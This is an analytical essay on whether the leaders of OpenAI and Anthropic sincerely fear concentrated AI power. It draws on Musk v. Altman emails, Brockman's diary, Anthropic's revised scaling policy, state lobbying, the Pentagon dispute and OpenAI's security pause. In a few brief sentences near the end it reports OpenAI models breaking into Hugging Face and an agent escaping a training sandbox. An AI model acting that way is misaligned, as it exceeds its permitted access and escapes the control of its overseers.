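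Most people who run large companies want several things at once, including money, influence, the respect of their colleagues and a good outcome for the world. Asking whether such a person is sincere is therefore less useful than asking how much they would give up for each aim. Suppose a company gives its concern about power a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives profit the remaining 1 − *w*. It accepts a measure that adds *s* units of protection and costs *m* units of profit when

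*w* × *s* > (1 − *w*) × *m*

If a measure adds two units of protection and costs one unit of profit, the company accepts it when *w* is above one third. If another adds one unit of protection and costs four of profit, the company accepts it only when *w* is above 0.8. A company that adopts the first and rejects the second therefore has a *w* between one third and 0.8. Its concern is real but does not come before everything else, and it would probably adopt many cheap safety measures and very few expensive ones.

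The relative weight of a person's motives can also change. Before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq in November, Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been part of Anthropic "from the start". Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expected public ownership to test that commitment. Amodei's own aims may not have changed, but he now has shareholders who bought at $83 and want the price to rise.

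A company, unlike its chief executive, may not weigh its motives in any one way. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes true believers in the company's mission, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and people looking forward to the share offering.

A company's staff might split into three equal groups and decide by majority whether to warn the public about AI and whether to release a model quickly. The first group thinks that AI is very dangerous and that quick releases are part of the remedy. The second agrees about the danger but opposes quick releases. The third thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants to release the model. The first and second groups vote for the warning, and the first and third vote for the release. The company does both, although only a third of its staff believe in doing both and nobody has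 said anything insincere.

Companies don't hold such votes, but the people who write their policy papers are often not the people who set their release dates, which has a similar result. This excuses Amodei less than it excuses his company, because he both signs the essays and runs the business. He should therefore explain the gap between what the essays say and what the company does.

### When motives matter

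Someone who stands to profit from a warning about AI may still be right about the danger, so the sensible response is to examine the evidence for that danger.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Anthropic's June paper a "bait and switch", which sounds like an accusation about motives. But he also argued that the paper's evidence showed faster programming tools under human supervision, which is different from AI that improves itself. METR's November assessment, which bears directly on that argument, supports Anthropic's claim that AI is greatly speeding up its research, though people there still choose most of the problems. The assessment would have been just as useful if Anthropic had written the paper purely to impress investors.

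Motives matter more when outsiders have to rely on a company's word. Let *q* be the chance that a company puts its stated concern first and keeps its promises for that reason. Let *v* be the chance that outsiders would discover a broken promise and punish it, and suppose that a company with other priorities keeps its word only in that case. The chance that it keeps the promise is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*

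A company's character matters much less when inspectors are good. If nobody can check, *v* is 0, and raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance from 50% to 80%. If *v* is 0.9, the same improvement in motive raises it only from 95% to 98%.

Much of what frontier developers promise is still close to the first case. Outsiders can't examine the models that a company keeps for its own staff, or see what the staff use them for. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, the public had to take its reason on trust. The company also uses its own judgement to decide who may have the full version of Mythos and when a new model is safe enough to sell. No rule could settle every such decision in advance, so somebody will always have some discretion, and that person's motives matter.

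Even a correct judgement of Amodei's or Altman's motives would be useful only while he kept his job and his priorities. A binding commitment can outlast both. Schelling observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since lenders would have only its promise to repay. The public is in much the same position when AI companies make voluntary promises such as the White House Accord, which has no penalties.

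## What private records show about the founders of OpenAI

An executive who only pretends to fear concentrated power has little reason to keep pretending in private. Much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another is now public because Musk sued the company and both sides published documents to support their case. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations to a charity and secretly turning the charity into a business.

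*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails and texts from 2015 to 2022. Musk's side put some of them in court filings, and OpenAI (2024) published others in its defence. Musk's lawyers wanted messages that made Altman and Brockman look greedy or dishonest, OpenAI wanted ones that made Musk look hungry for control, and neither had any reason to publish routine emails in which everyone behaved well.

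The emails were also written for someone else to read. In 2015 Altman was writing to Elon Musk, who already feared AI and whose money Altman wanted. Brockman's diary is the only one of these records that wasn't written to persuade a reader.

### An alternative to Google

In May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. More than six months before OpenAI existed, Altman was already making the argument about a worse actor developing AI first.

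A month later Altman described the aim as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", the distributed future that seemed safest to him. He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, govern it. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman was worried about one company controlling AI, but neither he nor Musk remarked that his plan left the hardest decisions to five men.

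In the same email, Altman advised releasing a public letter on AI regulation only after the project was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed. The message was probably sincere, since he had already told Musk in private that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But his advice is at least one early example for critics who suspect that AI companies time their warnings carefully.

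In December, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of OpenAI's opening announcement. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk also told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. They had therefore discussed this fear in private before voicing it in public, but it was also useful for hiring.

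Openness similarly served two purposes. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published copy warned Musk that giving AI away might be very dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

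Two months later a fact-checker for the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman planned to answer that this was best in the short term, but perhaps not later if a technology was dangerous. He also explained that wide access might be safe because many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. His answer was consistent with what Sutskever had written, but it left out recruitment.

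Musk expressed his fear of Google most strongly in February 2016, when Brockman asked how much to offer new researchers. Musk said to offer more because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk may have wanted to create a sense of urgency, but he didn't need to win Brockman over, so this is better evidence of real fear than the announcement. The exchange is weak evidence about DeepMind itself, since Musk gave no example of this philosophy.

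### Who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. In July Sutskever advised Musk and Brockman to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that exclusive access to a chip design from a start-up called Cerebras could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors, and that enough money would give the founders a real chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The founders were discussing how to keep the best hardware for themselves less than two years after promising that AI would not belong to the few.

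The founders agreed to set up a profit-making company and then argued about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60%. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, talked to Brockman and Sutskever in August and wrote down what they wanted. Their non-negotiable demand was an agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They also wanted bigger stakes for themselves. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

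On 13 September Musk described the board he had in mind. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the influence. He thought that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

Musk's rules for adding directors made this less reassuring. He could appoint four directors, the other founders would hold three seats, and each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of Musk's appointees could therefore have blocked every candidate and preserved his majority.

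Altman testified at the trial in May 2026 that Musk had said he wanted control only at first but would not sign a contract to that effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman also recalled his co-founders asking what would happen to Musk's control when he died, and Musk answering something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman had an obvious interest in telling the jury this, and the published emails don't mention it. The emails do support the rest of his account, since they show Musk asking for control at the start.

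A week after Musk described his board, Sutskever sent him an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create "an AGI dictatorship", and argued that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

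They also could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", the machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm against Musk on control when they had been ready to ignore the question.

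They also criticized themselves. They wrote that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions and kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier. They had not thought seriously about what success would mean for the world because doing so "seemed so hubristic".

This email is the strongest evidence in the collection that any of the founders feared concentrated power for its own sake. Both sides in the lawsuit released it, so it is not just one side's selection. Brockman and Sutskever also took a risk by sending it. They had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing Musk, and he answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

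They were still bargaining, however, and what they asked for on principle would also have given them more control of the company by giving Musk less. They did offer to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, but nobody accepted, so they never had to follow through.

Altman told Musk the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Zilis, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, sometimes found their messages childish, and wanted ten days away to think. The published emails don't include a reply from him to their questions about his motives.

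### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained through the lawsuit. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, the month of the "Honest Thoughts" email. In it, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

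When Musk's lawyers questioned him before the trial, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). By the time he testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company at its March valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Musk's lawyer asking why Brockman had not given most of it to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

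The events of September 2017 don't show whether Brockman cared more about preventing a dictatorship or about money, because turning Musk down kept power away from one man and also protected Brockman's prospects.

The entries for 6 November became central to the lawsuit because they bear on whether the founders were honest with Musk. The founders were discussing whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit or become a B-corp, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of a plan to deceive him.

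OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and argues that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. The lines that follow partly support this, because he then drafted a more guarded statement about wanting to see how much money they could raise. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit without Musk. But elsewhere in the entry he wrote that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a profit-making company, but without him. OpenAI complains that Musk quoted selectively, but its post omits the line about $1 billion.

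Six weeks after telling Musk how enthusiastic he was about the non-profit, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that they should work out the B-corp if the non-profit would not make them happy, according to these notes. He called his own views on the matter "weakly held".

Brockman also wrote that "right now we have this great position of power". In context he probably meant their leverage over Musk, not power over the world. Neither side has published an extract about an AGI dictatorship. This doesn't show that Brockman had no such fear, because the lawyers were looking for entries about money and broken promises. Still, the only record written just for its author gives the least support to the founders' public concern about power.

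Brockman held Musk to a demanding standard of sincerity, which could also be applied to Brockman and his billion. Musk had told the founders he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman questioned why Musk wouldn't give up on Mars and put his own money into OpenAI if he really believed that AGI would come first and change everything.

### Money and the moral high ground

In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and said he would cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave $38 million. By January 2018 he was writing that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla. This would have created a rival to Google by giving Musk the control that Brockman and Sutskever had refused him four months earlier.

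Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had just supplied an argument for the plan. OpenAI had set out to restrain Google, but he told Musk that a laboratory that could not compete with Google but kept publishing its research might be making things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale.

Brockman replied to Musk that their "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he said, they should try their best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. He wrote that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since it didn't matter who won if everyone died. He also wanted OpenAI to "communicate" this outlook and to "be perceived" as serving the public. In September, Musk had similarly told the others that they must "tell the story" of becoming a business without losing the moral high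 ground.

The need for money changed what the founders would accept. In 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its products. Musk said the offer made him nauseous, and Altman said he had the same reaction to the marketing terms. By December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Three months later he sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's profit-making arm, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the non-profit.

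In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that the structure still preserved a way to "give the AGI to humanity", that the board could cancel everyone's equity if safety required it, and that he owned none. He had asked Zilis how to respond and sent her a draft, so he took some care over this private text, but he sent it to Musk before she had commented.

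Altman's next known message on the subject, from February 2023, is closer to the language of 2017. After more public criticism from Musk, Altman called him his hero and wrote that he thought OpenAI's work had kept Google, and everyone else, from heading towards "unilateral control over AGI". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman texts Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Altman was trying to placate Musk by appealing to a fear he believed they shared. Musk registered xAI less than three weeks later.

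Nearly all the power these founders feared belonged to others. Musk feared Hassabis, Altman feared Google, and Brockman and Sutskever feared both Hassabis and Musk. None of them wrote that he should have less control because he might misuse it, although Brockman and Sutskever came close when they offered to make themselves easy to fire. Their fear was probably real, but it did not stop any of them from seeking a powerful position.

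### What the jury decided

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's diary in her order sending the case to trial. After the trial began, she said the case depended on whom the jurors would believe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive piece of evidence in the first two weeks of testimony.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to decide whom to believe about the founders' motives. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form has answers only to the questions about the time limit.

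Both sides have since claimed more than the jury decided. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but the jury didn't reach that issue. OpenAI says the jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence", which suggests the jury ruled on his accusations.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact. OpenAI has since said that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but it did not name the court and may have meant only that Gonzalez Rogers had accepted the verdict. A successful appeal on the time limit would reopen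 Musk's accusations without settling them, and they concern promises about a charity more than anyone's fear of concentrated power.

### Colleagues who distrusted Altman

Sutskever still had doubts about Altman after 2017. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people familiar with Altman's conduct, according to AI Directory. The two reporters drew on memos that Sutskever, Amodei and other employees had compiled at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

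Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but they were still Altman's colleagues when they compiled the memos, so commercial rivalry can't fully explain them. The private memos also give some support to Amodei's account of why he founded Anthropic, since he evidently distrusted Altman before he had his own company to promote. Distrusting Altman's honesty differs from fearing concentrated power, but it becomes a reason for that fear if he may end up in charge of AGI.

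Altman responded to the article in the blog post that compared the struggle over AGI to Tolkien's ring of power. His remark that people who have seen AGI can't stop trying to control it fairly describes the 2017 negotiations. It also applies to him, since his co-founders had asked in writing why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

All of these records come from disputes about one company. They show a great deal about what OpenAI's founders feared from Hassabis, but not what he was telling his own colleagues at the time. Anthropic's founders have explained why they left OpenAI mostly in essays and interviews that they knew would be public.

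## Commitments kept and abandoned when they became costly

Outsiders can read OpenAI's private emails but not Anthropic's. They can, however, see what both companies do when keeping a promise would hurt their interests. A kept promise is evidence of a company's priorities only if the company would have benefited from breaking it. A company can also have a good reason for breaking a promise, so its explanation should be considered alongside the most damaging alternative.

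### OpenAI's offer to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

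OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it made the offer, because it was a non-profit with little to sell. By 2026 it had investors to satisfy, and the condition for acting on the offer no longer looked unlikely to be met, since Anthropic was building models about as capable as OpenAI's.

OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the offer, and the Charter stayed online, but the offer is missing from the principles that Altman published in April 2026. Altman expects in them that OpenAI will sometimes have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is the closest the principles come to the offer, but a company can collaborate in this way and keep competing. Altman also promised in the essay to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain what had become of the offer.

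Altman's general explanation for changes is that OpenAI has to update its positions as it learns. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI let its offer to help another developer lapse once somebody might have asked it to follow through. Altman could also have reasonably argued that putting OpenAI's researchers and chips at Anthropic's disposal would in effect have merged two of the largest developers, leaving frontier AI in fewer hands.

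Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise, because OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI. The clause also applies only to a project that gets close "before we do", so OpenAI does not have to act on it while it believes it is ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in September 2023 that set stricter safeguards for each higher level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

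Anthropic adjusted the policy several times before it changed this promise. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards to a model, it decided that the security standard for that level need not cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz faults the company for changing requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient.

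On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire scaling policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

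| Situation | Promise before February 2026 | Promise since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival can't make such a case | Pause, though a footnote allowed exceptions | None |

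In 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its safety policy that let it lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In 2026, Anthropic made this exception its general approach. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The bottom row probably describes the current industry. Pachocki warned in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough, so it would be hard to argue that every close rival had a strong safety case. OpenAI and Google were also so close to Anthropic that it could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a highly capable model. So when Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the February terms would not have required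 it to wait.

Anthropic added some obligations in exchange. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the board, must both approve. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.

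Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as every other company is. The April revision that let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers added more than this clarification did.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, particularly in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results no longer showed that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. More powerful models were available by the time a slower laboratory trial finished. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide, since the research organisation RAND had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible". Above all,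 Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This last reason is the familiar argument about a worse actor, and it could already have been made in 2023. Rivals were always likely to carry on, and a promise to pause matters most when they do. The difference by 2026 was that the promise was closer to taking effect. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It acknowledged that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

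Anthropic's own account is therefore close to the harshest explanation, which is that the company dropped the promise because it would soon have had to keep it. The two differ over whether keeping the promise would have done any good. A company that sincerely believed it had to stay at the frontier and a company that cared only about revenue would both have made the same change.

Some people had relied on the old wording. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that discusses the rewrite, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was exactly that kind of commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund,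 calls the revision the most significant yet. Anthropic announced it openly and keeps every earlier version online, so outsiders can see what it gave up.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

A law could solve the problem Anthropic cited as its reason by requiring rivals to pause too. Both companies publicly call for regulation, and their lobbying shows more precisely which rules they will accept.

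In 2025, OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. San Francisco Public Press reported that before the law passed, legislators cut the fines, weakened whistleblower protections and removed a requirement for outside audits. Opponents of such laws then set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, and fought a similar bill in New York. Brockman was among the fund's first backers, though OpenAI distanced itself from it in May 2026.

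OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for "critical harms", such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this protection as the bill's central provision.

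In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a legal scholar says that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind. Proving that a company intended a disaster caused by AI would be very hard. OpenAI defended the Illinois bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Nine days after the article appeared, Altman published his promise of democratic control over AI.

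By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. It told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the protection from liability, that it had been "silent on the provision", and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. The bill's sponsor, however, had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. OpenAI had also testified for the bill, so it can't easily disown the bill's central provision. Transformer wondered whether OpenAI had come to appreciate the stakes or whether its head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, was just "reading the room".

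OpenAI then joined Anthropic in supporting a stronger bill, SB 315, and this one became law. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the California and New York laws do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also let employees report problems anonymously and update them each month on their reports.

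In August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, calling the cost of such rules a possible "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the new rules might be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI itself had told California's governor that early-stage firms often can't absorb such costs. For now, the new rules would have little effect on start-ups, because SB 53 applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

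OpenAI's support for audits had limits in Massachusetts. The state's *Senate No. 3224* would require large developers to update a risk report at least every 180 days and hire an independent auditor every year. Anthropic backed the state's AI safety provisions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI objected to them, warned against "fragmented oversight" and recommended a requirement like the one in Illinois. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, cited Massachusetts as a place where OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory audits while publicly calling for restraint. He is right that OpenAI resisted the stronger rules, but by then it was willing to accept an annual audit.

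OpenAI plausibly wants a single, moderate set of rules everywhere. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism," in which the company tries to set national policy one state at a time while Congress is deadlocked. This would explain why it supports audits in Illinois and resists going further in Massachusetts.

Anthropic's lobbying has matched its public position more closely. But the laws it supports would require little that it doesn't already do, so supporting them is a weaker test of its priorities than its dispute with the Pentagon.

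### The Pentagon's demand

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of War (the new name for the defence department). The department already used Claude on its classified networks, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

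In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, issued a day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. He knew the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. A senior official had earlier said the government would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Axios, as cited by Scientific American.

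The government carried out much of the threat. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in sales, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

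The ban is on public record, but the sum is Anthropic's own estimate, made while it was suing the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that appeal judges who refused to suspend one of the designations called the damage "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". The dispute did not keep investors away from Anthropic's share offering in November either.

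Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. His objection to surveillance is directly about power. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons is mostly that today's AI is too unreliable. He thinks such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and he offered to help improve them. But he argued that, without proper oversight, they can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops do.

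A cynic could say Anthropic held out to protect its reputation, since it competes for researchers and customers who care about safety and might have lost some of them by giving in. But it could have tried to protect its reputation with a smaller sacrifice, as OpenAI did.

Within hours of Trump's ban, Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified networks. He said it included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the contract permitted all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and safeguards OpenAI would operate itself. After an outcry, OpenAI added explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

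If OpenAI's safeguards work, it obtained much the same protection Anthropic wanted without being punished. But if its limits only repeat the law, it accepted what Anthropic had refused, since Amodei objected that the law allows too much. The public can't tell which is true because the work is classified.

The government's main objection was that Anthropic itself had too much power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, who feared that Anthropic could change the model or its guardrails. He also doubted that the software would keep working, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. It also denied having a "kill switch" and said, as it did again in March,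 that no private company should be involved in operational decisions.

People who worry about private power should take Michael's objection seriously, because an elected government's forces would depend on rules a company had written. But Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, and the government was free to buy elsewhere. This arrangement gives a company far less power than a hidden loyalty in a model would.

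Hegseth punished Anthropic with two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

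The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. That would make Anthropic's refusal much harder to repeat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

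This refusal is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that its concern about power is sincere. The government had announced the penalty for refusing, the company incurred it, and a competitor showed that an easier option was available. But the refusal limited what the government could do with Claude, not Anthropic's own power or the pace of its research. In the same week, the company had loosened the promise that might have limited those.

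### OpenAI's partial pause

In August, less than a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking. It slowed development by pausing some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Quiroz-Gutierrez connects the pause to the threshold, while Axios connects it to the break-in. Both probably contributed. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level during development as well as before release, so the pause kept an existing commitment.

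OpenAI said that tightening security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. It gave no figures, and no outsider has confirmed this. It released Astra in early September, so any delay to that model probably lasted only weeks.

Self-interest explains this pause better than it explains Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits, stricter laws and nervous investors. A developer that can't contain its models also puts its own systems at risk. The pause still shows that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work when a danger is concrete and directly affects the company, which it hadn't shown before. But OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to resume, and it had to pause again in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

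OpenAI also had no formal policy at the time for reporting serious incidents to the public. OpenAI's Dean Ball said his preference was "to have one" when Axios asked which policy he would prefer.

### Revenue that Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has published a figure with such a claim only once, in his February statement, where he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

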